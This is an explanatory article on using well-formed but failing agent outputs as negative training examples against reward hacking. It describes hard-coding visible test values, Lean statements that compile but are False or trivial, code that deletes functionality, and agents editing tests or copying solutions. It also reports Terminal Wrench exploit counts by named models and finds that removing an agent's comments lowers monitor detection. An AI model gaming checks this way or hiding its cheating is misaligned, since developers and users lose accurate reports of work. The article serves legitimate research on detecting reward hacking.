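# Well-formed but failing agent outputs as negative examples against reward hacking

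## What is a hard negative trajectory, and what does it fail?

A hard negative is a rejected training example that is difficult to tell from an accepted one. In work on AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by writing code, calling tools or browsing the web), the term covers attempts that are well-formed but fail the task. For example, the program compiles, the database query runs or the web order goes through, but the result is not what the user wanted. Developers train models to prefer correct attempts over these, usually to make agents more capable but sometimes to reduce reward hacking. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the designers wanted that reward to measure. Improving capability and reducing reward hacking call for different examples.

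### One task, four outputs

Suppose an agent makes four attempts to write a Python function, `is_leap(year)`, that returns True for leap years in the Gregorian calendar and False otherwise. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. The agent works in a folder where it can read the task description and a test file with three cases: 2023 (False), 2024 (True) and 2000 (True). It cannot see four other test cases: 1900 (False), 2028 (True), 2100 (False) and 2400 (True).

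| Output | Body of the function | Parses? | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | `return (year % 4 == 0` | No | Cannot run | Cannot run |
| Honest near-miss | `return year % 4 == 0` | Yes | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Exploit | `return year in (2000, 2024)` | Yes | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Correct | `return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | Yes | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

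A form check is a quick mechanical test of an output's shape, such as whether it parses, compiles or matches a schema (a fixed list of required fields and their types). Here the form check is the Python parser, which rejects the broken function because of its missing bracket. Semantic acceptance is the judgement that an output does what the task requires. In this example it is based on hidden tests; elsewhere it may come from a proof that two formulas are equivalent, from a person, or from a model acting as judge. The near-miss and the exploit both pass the form check but fail semantic acceptance, so they are hard negatives. The broken function is an easy negative because it fails the form check.

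An honest near-miss is a real attempt at the task that contains an error, here the forgotten century rule. An exploit gets its reward through a weakness in the grader rather than by doing the task. The hard-coded function contains no calendar rule, only the two years for which the tests require True.

Both outputs pass two of the four hidden cases, so the hidden score does not separate them, but they fail on opposite cases. The near-miss gets 1900 and 2100 wrong, and the exploit gets 2028 and 2400 wrong. If the hidden tests had included only 1900 and 2100, the exploit would have passed and the near-miss would have failed. The exploit would then be a wrongly accepted output, which is a failure that the acceptance test labels as a success. The opposite error is a wrongly rejected output, which is a correct output that the test labels as a failure.

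*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a similarly designed benchmark of 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems. The researchers gave each agent a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them, all of which the agent could read and edit. They held back 30 percent of the test cases for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agent. A solution that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one counted as suspected reward hacking.

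That sorting rule misclassified some legitimate attempts that failed a single held-out test because the code was slow or missed an edge case. It also misclassified three cases in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed every visible and held-out test with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem. Claude Code sometimes hard-coded only a few of the answers and failed the visible tests, so an attempted exploit does not always earn the reward.

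Reading the code can expose exploits that test scores miss. *TestJack* (2026), a work on auditing coding benchmarks, describes a mechanical first step, which is to list the literal values in the agent's code and in the tests, then inspect by hand every value that appears in both. Common constants such as 0 are usually harmless. In the leap-year task, this check would flag 2000 and 2024 in the exploit but not the 4, 100 and 400 in the correct solution, which come from the calendar rule and appear nowhere in the tests. A second step is to change the special-cased input slightly. For example, changing 2024 to 2028 breaks the exploit. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies this behaviour as "visible-test overfitting", a category that also includes code that branches on file paths or on the names of test data.

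Some outputs fall in a grey zone between a near-miss and an exploit. Gabor and colleagues describe "heuristic solutions", such as code that solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed value for large ones because that value is usually right. They class these as misaligned behaviour but not as blatant reward hacking, since a heuristic might be the agent's best effort. The leap-year near-miss could also fall in this zone. An agent might write `year % 4 == 0` because it forgot the century rule, or because it noted the rule but saw in the test file that no visible case requires it. The code is the same either way, so only a record of how the agent arrived at it could distinguish the two cases.

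### Trajectories, policies and reward

That record is the trajectory: the agent's messages, actions, tool results and final output over one attempt. Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving Agents*, write it as a sequence

e = (u, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ)

in which u is the instruction, each a is an action by the agent and each o is what the agent observes in return. The policy is the model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence of actions. A rollout is one trajectory that the trainer samples from the policy during training.

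The form check and the acceptance test mostly assess the end of a trajectory, but their label applies to all of it. Jung and colleagues give an example from ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks, in which the agent had to grow a lemon. It collected soil, planted the seeds and managed the pollination, but got the last action wrong. The trajectory scored 0.50 out of 1 and counted as a failure, although most of its steps were sound. Transcripts can help establish why an output fails, but if one shows an agent reading the test file and then writing matching constants, *TestJack* counts it as supporting evidence of an exploit, never as primary evidence.

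An agent can hack its reward through a trajectory with no malformed or illegal steps. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, ran into other boats and never finished the race, but its average score was 20 percent higher than human players'.

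A better score table would have fixed that game, but such repairs have limits. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) calls two reward functions unhackable, roughly, if no change of policy can raise the expected reward on one while lowering it on the other. When all stochastic policies are allowed (those that may choose their actions with some randomness), two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. But useful unhackable pairs always exist when the policies are limited to deterministic ones or to a finite set of stochastic ones. So whether a test suite is safe to train on depends partly on what the policy is able to do.

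### How training uses a rejected example

In the leap-year task a program computes the reward. Many tasks have no such program, and developers then train a reward model, a learned scorer of outputs. A common way to do this is to show it pairs of responses to the same input, one preferred and one rejected. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, set out the usual formula, which goes back to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952:

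P(y⁺ preferred over y⁻) = σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the model's scores for the preferred and the rejected response, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. A reward model fitted to pairs in this way is often called a preference model. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably, though strictly a preference model is one kind of reward model.

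Under this formula, a pair is harder when the model gives the right preference a lower probability. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the correct leap-year function at 2.0, the hard-coded one at 1.9 and the broken one at −3.0. The correct and broken functions differ by 5, so the model already gives the right preference a probability of about 99 percent. It has little left to learn from that pair, because the training update shrinks as a pair gets easier. The correct and hard-coded functions differ by only 0.1, which gives a probability of about 52 percent, so the model has more to learn from that pair. Hardness depends on both the pair and the model's current state, so a pair that is hard early in training may be easy later.

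Two other methods change the policy itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred trajectory relative to the rejected one in comparison with a fixed reference model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of rollouts for the same input and reinforces each one according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the mean reward of the group:

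Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that Baldo and colleagues leave out.

Suppose the four leap-year functions are scored as one group. If the reward is 1 for passing all the visible tests and 0 otherwise, the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. The hard-coded function and the correct one both get an advantage of +0.25, so training makes both more likely. If the hidden tests decide the reward, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The correct function then gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25, so the hard-coded function is penalized only as much as the one with the missing bracket. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't distinguish hard negatives from other failures. A developer who wants to give them special weight has to select them, pair them with correct outputs or grade them separately.

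### Where the idea comes from

Selecting difficult negatives is a much older practice than language models. Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, needed examples of image patches that are not faces, and almost any patch of a photograph qualifies. They started with a small set, trained the detector, ran it on random images, added the patches it misclassified as faces to the negatives, and trained again. They called this a "boot-strap" strategy. Their training database held 4,150 faces and 43,166 non-faces.

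Researchers in text retrieval also used hard negatives, but made them difficult in a different way. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained a system to find passages that answer a question. Their hard negatives were passages that shared most of the question's words but did not contain the answer. With 31 ordinary negatives per question, the system placed an answer among its top five passages for 52.1 percent of questions. Adding one hard negative per question raised this to 65.0 percent, and adding a second gave no further gain. In a simpler training scheme with seven negatives per question, however, replacing random negatives with hard ones made the top-20 results slightly worse. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, picked hard negatives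 from the whole collection of texts because they argued that negatives from within a training batch are mostly uninformative.

Research on language models uses several terms for hard negatives. Jung and colleagues use "hard negatives", while other papers use "near-misses" or "false successes". *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses "plausible negative samples" for responses in the required format whose reasoning looks sound but whose answer is wrong. Its method trains a separate model to produce them, using a reward function that nearly matches the definition of a hard negative. A well-formed wrong answer earns the highest reward, with a bonus for the quality of the reasoning and a penalty for breaking the format.

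The two older traditions differ in what made a negative hard, and agents can produce both kinds. The retrieval passages were hard because they looked like correct ones, as an honest near-miss does. The false faces were hard because the detector at the time accepted them, just as the current grader accepts an exploit. Unlike the photographs, which did not change in response to the detector, a policy in training moves towards whatever its grader still overrates.

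### Near-misses and exploits teach different things

Much of the work on hard negatives for agents covers only near-misses. Jung and colleagues trained an auxiliary "failure agent" to produce failures close to success, then used these as rejected examples for the main agent. They counted a failed trajectory as a hard negative if its reward was at least 0.6. They would have preferred 0.7 or 0.8, but fewer than 1 percent of cases scored that high. In one shopping task, the agent had to buy a machine-washable curtain of a given size for under 60 dollars. An agent trained by an earlier method bought an early search result without checking its washability or final price, and scored 0.50. The failure agent checked washability, size and price and chose the matching variant, but still failed, scoring 0.75.

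Training on such examples improved the main agent. With Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, average reward across the test environments was 64.1, compared with 58.3 for the earlier method, which pairs expert trajectories with the agent's own failures. But the experiment measured only task reward and did not test for reward hacking. It defines a failure as any trajectory with a reward below 1, so a trajectory that got the full reward by exploiting the environment would count as a success and could never appear among the negatives.

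The leap-year task shows why the choice of negatives matters. If the negative is `year % 4 == 0`, it differs from the correct function in the century rule. A model could learn from this pair to handle that rule or to look harder for edge cases, but the pair has nothing to do with copying answers out of a test file. Pairing the correct function with `year in (2000, 2024)` does address copying, though it may not make the model any better at calendars. Training on near-misses may therefore make an agent more skilled without affecting its reward hacking. It could help indirectly, since an agent that can solve a task has less reason to cheat on it, but a higher task score does not show that the agent cheats less.

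Baldo and colleagues built negative examples from behaviours that their reward model seemed to favour without good reason. They used a language model to list these behaviours from the rollouts of a policy that wrote replies for clinical counselling. They then made about 15,000 new pairs of replies for retraining the reward model. Each rejected reply showed at least one of the listed behaviours, while each preferred reply showed none and scored in the top quarter.

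Exploits are harder to identify in open-ended writing than in code, where a hard-coded list of years is wrong even in a single output. When training used only the reward model, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. A single counselling reply that begins this way is harmless, so a judge who sees only that reply has no reason to reject it.

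## Which outputs pass a check of form without doing the task?

Formal mathematics separates form from meaning more cleanly than ordinary programming does, because the two are checked separately. In autoformalization, a model translates a mathematical problem from English into Lean, a programming language whose compiler can verify proofs. The compiler checks the form of the translation, but it cannot check whether the translation states the problem the user had in mind, so a person or a second language model has to do that.

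### What the Lean compiler verifies

Every expression in Lean has a type, such as a natural number, a set of real numbers or a proposition. The compiler accepts a theorem if every name in it exists, every function receives arguments of the right type, and the whole expression is a proposition. If there is a proof, Lean also checks that it proves that exact proposition. Translators usually have no proof yet, so they end the theorem with `sorry`, which Lean accepts in place of any proof.

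Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*, give an example from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. The problem asks how many regions n great circles in general position make on a sphere. The answer is n² − n + 2. One model translated the problem as follows:

`theorem putnam_1964_b4 : ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (n ^ 2 - n + 2 : ℕ) = n ^ 2 - n + 2 := by sorry`

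This theorem states that n² − n + 2 equals itself. It contains no sphere, circles or regions. It compiles because an equation between two natural numbers is a proposition. Replacing `sorry` with a real proof would take one step, and Lean would then accept a complete proof that has nothing to do with the problem.

Other wrong translations stay much closer to the source. Another Putnam problem describes a set S of rational numbers that is closed under addition and multiplication. For every rational r, exactly one of three things holds: r is in S, −r is in S, or r is 0. The task is to prove that S is the set of positive rationals. One of Su and colleagues' models wrote "at least one" instead of "exactly one", which makes the theorem false because the set of all rationals now meets every condition. The judge model gave this translation 0.5 out of 1, compared with 0 for the great circles translation.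 By the definitions used here, the "at least one" translation looks like an honest near-miss, while the tautology would be an exploit if compiling alone earned the reward.

### Removing one check at a time

In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) show what happens when compiling alone earns the reward. They used GRPO to train a small model (7 billion parameters) on 859 problems without reference translations. The full reward was 1 if the output compiled and a language model judged it consistent with the original problem, and 0 otherwise. They then removed each condition in turn and tested the resulting models on ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate-level problems.

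| Reward in training | Compiles | Judged consistent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |
| Compiler and judge | 35.58% | 57.14% | 26.15% |

With the compiler alone, the model quickly learned to give the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. For a problem about complex functions with a constant imaginary part, it wrote:

`theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry`

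`False` is Lean's standard proposition that has no proof, but it is well-formed, so the theorem compiles. Only the theorem's name relates to the problem, and it refers to the real part instead of the imaginary part. This theorem is impossible to prove, unlike the great-circles tautology, but the compiler accepts both because it doesn't check whether a statement is true or relevant to the problem.

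The GRPO formula helps explain why a model would get stuck there. `False` compiles whatever the problem is, so it gets an above-average reward in any group where some other rollouts fail to compile, and training reinforces it on problem after problem. Once every rollout in a group compiles, all the rewards equal the group's mean and every advantage is zero, so the rewards no longer push the model towards a relevant statement. Huang and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and did not report whether it would have prevented the collapse.

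When trained with the judge alone, the model learned to copy the English wording of the problem into its response. The copy passed the judge because it was consistent with the problem, but only one output in 371 compiled. A judge of meaning can therefore be gamed, just as a compiler can. Here the two exploits did not overlap, since `False` failed the judge and copied English failed the compiler.

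The combined reward did much better, but the sample translation that Huang and colleagues print from this model is still wrong. The problem assumes that the imaginary part of f is constant. The translation assumes only that if f(z) = f(w), then f(z) and f(w) have equal imaginary parts, which is true of any function. It also assumes that every set of complex numbers is open, which is false. This makes the theorem vacuous, meaning it is true only because no case can meet its conditions.

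Huang and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned to fool its judge. They reviewed by hand 100 samples from their model and 100 from an existing translator that they had not trained with this reward. Among outputs that compiled, a language model accepted 50.4 percent of those from their model, and the human review accepted 38.8 percent. For the other translator, the figures were 37.4 and 25.0 percent. The language model's acceptance rate was about 12 points too high in both cases, so they found no evidence of reward hacking. But this language model was not the main training judge, so the test could have missed tricks that worked only on the training judge.

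### How many compiling translations are wrong?

All eight systems tested in *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) produced some translations that compiled but failed a check of meaning. The systems translated 227 statements from four university textbooks. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models from different companies each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The gap between the share of translations that compiled and the share accepted ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points across the systems.

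The gap was largest for the paper's own agent, which could request drafts from a specialized translator, search Lean's library and read the compiler's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7 percent. Three human reviewers then examined all 67 translations that had compiled but been rejected. The majority confirmed 54 as real errors, which account for 23.8 points of the 29.5-point gap, and considered the other 13 faithful.

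To test the judges on an independent sample, Zhang and colleagues used 60 randomly chosen statements translated by another company's system. One output was missing, and on the other 59 the automatic criterion agreed with the human majority 54 times (91.5 percent). It was more reliable when it accepted a translation (humans confirmed 44 of 46) than when it rejected one (10 of 13).

A small gap in percentage points does not always mean careful translation, because a system that rarely compiles has little room for a gap. The counts give a clearer picture:

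| System | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, single attempt | 65 | 62 | 5% |
| GPT-5.2, single attempt | 54 | 45 | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 agent, compiler feedback only | 203 | 127 | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 agent, all tools | 198 | 131 | 34% |
| Kimina-Prover (217 statements) | 24 | 10 | 58% |

The denominator in the last column is the number of translations that compiled. Kimina-Prover, a model built to prove theorems, had a gap of only 6.5 points, yet more than half of its compiling translations failed.

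The second and third rows also show that letting GPT-5.2 read the compiler's error messages and try again added 82 accepted translations, but raised the number that compiled and were rejected from 9 to 76. This happened without any training. The agent was repairing its drafts, and a repair can remove some of the meaning along with the part that caused the error. One translation was of the condition that a function takes every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version introduces the original loop but never uses it. It requires only that some shrinkable loop exist, which is always true because a loop that stays at one point qualifies.

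Another error came from a convention in Lean's library. The source statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent translated this almost word for word. But Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions without containing the identity. One judge gave the translation 10 and the other 6, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

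In *SAGE*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) found that compiler feedback helped more when the translator could see an informal proof of each problem. On 300 competition problems, feedback raised the share of translations that compiled from 68.0 to 95.0 percent, and the share that also satisfied an independent judge from 52.7 to 75.0 percent, so most of the repaired translations met the judge's standard. Without the informal proofs, the share that compiled rose by 33.7 points, but the share that passed both checks rose by only 13.0. Part of that difference arose because the judge often rejected translations that left the answer open.

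Adding a judge to the training reward does not close the gap between compiling and faithful translations either. Su and colleagues trained a model on worked translations and then with GRPO, giving zero for outputs that did not compile and a judge's score for the rest. On problems from the Chinese university entrance exam, GRPO at best raised compilation from 61.8 to 77.6 percent and faithful translation from 41.0 to 51.4 percent. The gap grew by 5.4 points, but about 66 percent of the compiling translations were faithful both before and after. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, compiler feedback lowered that share from 83 to 63 percent. Su and colleagues used the same model for the training reward and the final evaluation, and did not compare its scores with human judgements.

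The gap also looks different in newer models. Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose translations compiled for 94.3 and 96.0 percent of them in a single attempt. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations of 83.3 percent of the statements for each model and rejected 54 compiling translations in total. Two other models, one of them Opus 5.5, reviewed these rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. Opus 5.5 was therefore reviewing some of its own translations, but Lean proofs showed that nine of the rejected translations were equivalent to ones the judge had accepted.

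The arithmetic makes this result less surprising. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of good translations and wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad ones. If 30 percent of a system's translations that compile are bad, 79 percent of those the judge rejects are actually bad. If only 1 percent are bad, the figure falls to 8 percent. A developer who collects rejected, well-formed outputs from a strong model may therefore be collecting mostly correct work.

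### Guessed answers and missing definitions

Many competition problems are questions, but a Lean theorem must be a statement. A translator asked only to translate "Find the minimum of f" can write that a minimum exists, without giving its value. A model can instead guess 42 and write that f is never below 42, which also compiles. Hirtz and colleagues call this answer leakage and used a language model to look for it in translations made without access to a solution.

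A system that translated in one step and then revised its work leaked an answer in 70.9 percent of cases. The paper's own system, Sage, used the same model but split the work into four stages with explicit rules against solving the problem, and it leaked an answer in 2.7 percent. The audit counts correct guesses as well as wrong ones, so a leak is not always a mathematical error. But 80.6 percent of the one-step system's rejected translations were flagged as stating a false theorem.

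The independent judge nevertheless accepted more of the guessing system's translations as both compiling and faithful (55.3 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Sage). Hirtz and colleagues traced this to the examples in the judge's instructions, which show a translation with the answer filled in being accepted and one that treats the answer differently being rejected. They classified 76.8 percent of the judge's rejections of Sage's translations as objections to leaving the answer open. In this setting, a guessed answer could pass both the compiler and the judge.

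A second audit counts placeholders. Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` in definitions as well as in proofs, so a model can define a problem's central object as `sorry` and state a theorem about it that compiles even though the object is undefined. A model can also move the difficult part into a supporting lemma and leave the lemma unproved. Hirtz and colleagues therefore require exactly one placeholder, at the end of the main theorem. Their program removes comments and text strings before counting. Violations were rare, at 0.5 to 2.3 percent across the systems they compared.

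If a formal theorem leaves the answer open, a prover may be able to prove it without finding the answer. A natural translation of "Determine all real numbers x such that x² − 4 = 0" is that there is a set containing exactly the numbers that satisfy the equation. A prover can offer "the set of numbers that satisfy the equation", and Lean will accept the proof with no `sorry` in it, even though the prover hasn't found 2 and −2. Translating a yes-or-no question as "P or not P" has the same defect, since one can prove that statement in classical logic without settling whether P is true.

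Hirtz and colleagues propose asking for a finite list of numbers instead of a set. The prover then has to write down 2 and −2 before proving that the list is complete. This works only when the problem has finitely many solutions, and a translator has to know that in advance.

### Programs that pass their tests by doing less

Software engineers had the same problem before language models wrote code. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined three automatic program repair systems in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (2015). These systems tried many small edits to a faulty program and kept any edit that made the program pass its tests. The best known, GenProg, had reportedly repaired 55 faults in large open-source programs.

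Some of the scripts that tested GenProg's patches checked only whether the program exited without an error code, not whether its output was right. When Qi and colleagues also checked the output, GenProg had passing patches for 18 of the 55 faults and correct patches for only 2. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to removing functionality from the program.

Deleting code can pass a test suite because the tests don't cover every feature. Suppose a program crashes while reading a certain kind of image, and one test contains such an image. Deleting the code that handles it stops the crash. If no other test needs that code, the whole suite passes, but users lose the feature. Some of the patches Qi and colleagues examined also introduced security vulnerabilities.

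They then built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found passing patches for at least as many faults as each of the three earlier systems, and correct patches for at least as many. The earlier systems could also insert and rearrange code, but this helped little on these faults. The earlier systems had no model of the tests and no objective beyond passing them, so a search process can find exploits without anything resembling an intention to cheat.

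### What coding agents do

A language-model agent can find the same kind of shortcut and several others, because it can read its environment and act on it. The most familiar kind is fitting code to the visible test cases, as with the hard-coded leap years. The nearest equivalent in Lean is writing a guessed answer into the theorem, since both put a particular value where the task calls for something general.

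Agents also make code look complete when part of it is missing. They may write a function that returns a default value instead of computing one, or suppress an error so that the program finishes normally. Both resemble GenProg's deletions and the definition filled with `sorry`. The program builds and runs, so it passes a test that checks only whether it runs. Agents that operate a desktop or a browser can fail similarly by reporting that a task is finished when the required change never took effect.

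Another kind of exploit targets the grader. An agent with permission to edit the test files can weaken or skip a test, or change the script that reports the result. Gabor and colleagues monitored the test files in *EvilGenie* for such edits. The model in the Lean experiments couldn't tamper with the grader, because it only submitted text to a compiler that it couldn't change. An agent that can also search the machine or the project's history may find a reference solution and copy it. The copied code can be correct, and then no test of the output will reveal the copying. *Terminal Wrench* and the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* both collect exploits by agents that use tools.

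### Why the cheapest passing output need not be a solution

In each of these domains, far more outputs pass the form check than complete the task. To complete the task, a Lean theorem about great circles has to define the circles, their position and the regions between them, which took more than 20 lines in the reference translation. The compiler accepts any well-formed proposition, even one short line. Similarly, a repaired program should keep all its features, but the test suite checks only the features it has tests for.

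Low-effort outputs are also easier to reinforce in training because the same output often works on many tasks. `False` compiles for every problem, so each new problem gives the model more practice at the same shortcut. Learning to translate faithfully is harder because each problem needs a different translation, and a model that rarely succeeds at first gets little reward to learn from.

How much this matters depends on the model as well as the check. For a weak translator, a faithful theorem is much harder to produce than one that merely compiles. The faithful theorem seems almost as easy for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, at least for textbook statements they may have seen before. A shortcut gives such models less advantage on these tasks, though it may still give them a large one on harder tasks.

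A stricter check removes the crudest outputs first. Any judge that reads the problem will reject `False`, and most will reject a tautology. The wrong outputs that remain have "at least one" in place of "exactly one", or use a matrix inverse that Lean defines in an unexpected way. These are the harder negatives, but judges and human reviewers also disagree most about them.

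## How are hard negatives found or made?

Developers often already have hard negatives, because sampling many attempts and keeping only the good ones leaves behind attempts that ran properly but did the wrong thing. These discarded attempts may include few exploits, though, and a strong model may produce few failures of any kind. Researchers have therefore also told agents to cheat, edited correct outputs to make them wrong, and trained models to fail convincingly.

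### Sorting ordinary attempts

Kolekar, Sisman and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, trained an agent to answer questions about advertising campaigns at Amazon. The agent receives a question in English, writes a plan in business terms, and then writes code that requests the data and computes the answer. The researchers had no human-written solutions to long tasks of this kind. Instead, they used existing models to generate over 100,000 attempts and ran these through three gates in order:

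| Gate | What it rejects | Attempts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Code that crashes, makes a failed data request or times out | 42,100 |
| Completeness | Results that are empty or lack a requested figure | 20,500 |
| Meaning | Plans or code that do not match the question, according to a panel of language models | 22,300 |
| (Accepted) | | 15,100 |

The first two gates check form and the third tests semantic acceptance, so the 22,300 attempts that passed the first two and failed the third are hard negatives. They make up 60 percent of the attempts that reached the third gate. Running the form checks first also saves money, because the panel doesn't have to read the 62,600 attempts that a simple program can reject.

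Kolekar and colleagues list the kinds of failure they saw when testing their agents, including misreading which figure a question refers to and adding up data at the wrong level, such as for a whole campaign instead of one advertisement. Code with either mistake can run and return a plausible number.

Kolekar and colleagues do not report using the hard negatives. They fine-tuned the agent on the 15,100 accepted attempts, then trained it with GRPO on eight new attempts per question. The finished agent scored 9.6 points higher than a baseline that had the full database documentation in its prompt. This result is not evidence for or against training on the discarded attempts.

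Most of the 22,300 rejected attempts are probably near-misses rather than exploits, because nobody had trained the models that wrote them to pass these gates. Some may be correct work that the panel wrongly rejected, since the paper doesn't report the panel's accuracy. Sorting can only collect exploits that the last gate rejects, so any exploit that passed all three gates would be among the accepted attempts, where the agent would learn to imitate it.

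### Telling agents to cheat

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, set out to collect exploits. They used tasks in which an agent works at a computer's command line, for example to configure a service or train a model. Each task comes with a verifier, which is a set of automated tests that decides whether the agent gets the reward. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and added an instruction to each prompt that told the agent to get past the verifier by some means other than a proper solution. They ran over 40,000 trials.
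2. A language model read each trajectory and labelled it as a serious exploit, a less serious hack, a legitimate solution or an attempt that earned no reward.
3. The researchers selected the 395 tasks with at least one hack and ran more trials on them.
4. Using manual spot checks and automated classification, they confirmed that 331 of these tasks could be hacked, or about 18 percent of the original set.

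A later paper, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), puts the number of tasks at 323 but gives the same number of exploit trajectories, 3,632. These exploits all come from the second round of trials, in which the three models behaved quite differently:

| Model | Exploits | Legitimate solutions | No reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,119 | 1,027 | 316 |
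| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,495 | 38 | 630 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,018 | 151 | 495 |

The dataset also contains 2,352 trajectories in which the models solved the tasks legitimately without the added instruction. In 62 percent of the exploits, the agent's solution passed the tests but contained no real logic. Sorting would miss these hard negatives if the verifier were the final check.

Every exploit trajectory collected this way contains the instruction to cheat in its first message. A model trained to distinguish exploits from ordinary solutions could succeed by recognizing that instruction, without learning anything about cheating. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) therefore excludes the original exploit trajectories from both training and evaluation.

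The agents' comments also make exploits easier to detect. Bercovich and colleagues rewrote the comments in one copy of each exploit to remove any mention of hacking, and in another copy they kept only the commands and their results. GPT-5.4 then rated how suspicious each version looked. At a threshold where it flagged 5 percent of the ordinary solutions, it caught 82 percent of the original exploits, 62 percent of the rewritten ones and 44 percent of those with no comments. Part of this drop may come from losing real evidence, since an agent that cheats without being told to may also explain what it is doing.

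The legitimate solutions in the table make a better comparison than the ordinary ones, because the agents that wrote them had received the same instruction to cheat. But Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 84 percent of them, so a trained model could learn to recognize Claude's style instead of the cheating. Pairing each exploit with a legitimate solution by the same model to the same task would remove both clues, but Gemini wrote too few legitimate solutions to pair with most of its exploits.

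Bercovich and colleagues relied mainly on a language model for their labels. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead plants two known weaknesses, a hidden solution and readable tests, in a set of 89 command-line tasks, and software records whether the agent uses either one. These labels don't depend on a judge's opinion, but the software cannot detect exploits the researchers did not plant.

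Neither dataset shows that an agent told to cheat, or given a planted opportunity, cheats in the same way as one that discovers an exploit during training. The actions in *Terminal Wrench* are real and fooled real verifiers, but that doesn't establish how often a model would take them without the instruction. A developer would need to know that frequency before deciding which exploits matter most.

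### Editing correct outputs

Another way to make a hard negative is to introduce an error into a good output. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for part of Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 trajectory pairs for testing reward models. Both trajectories in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools, but one is better. The researchers first removed trajectories with malformed tool calls or outright execution failures, so the worse trajectory is usually a hard negative.

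About 70 percent of the trajectories are natural attempts by various models. Another 8 percent contain errors introduced by fixed rules, such as dropping one of the user's conditions, changing a number in a budget or repeating a failed tool call unchanged. The remaining 22 percent are minimal edits, in which a language model added one fault to a high-scoring trajectory. It could change only the text that the agent wrote to the user, not the tool calls or their results.

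A small edit keeps the length and style of the original, so a reward model has to detect the fault itself. The researchers discarded edits that changed the user's request, contradicted the tool results by accident or noticeably changed the text's length. In most categories, the better and worse trajectories have almost the same average length. The exception is requests the agent should refuse, where the worse trajectories average 2,233 tokens (word fragments) and the better ones 1,219. Most refusal pairs can't have come from small edits, and a reward model might do well on them by scoring shorter trajectories higher.

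The minimal edits leave the tool calls unchanged, so the agent's actions are still correct and only its account of them is wrong. A reward model trained on these pairs alone could learn to check the text and ignore the actions.

The researchers labeled each trajectory with the median of scores from 1 to 5 given by a panel of language models. They reviewed cases where the panel disagreed widely and discarded those that remained unclear. They then asked a language model to compare the two trajectories in each pair, and kept the pair only if the result agreed with the scores. Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs and mostly agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.71 and 0.86), but the paper does not report how often they agreed with the benchmark's labels.

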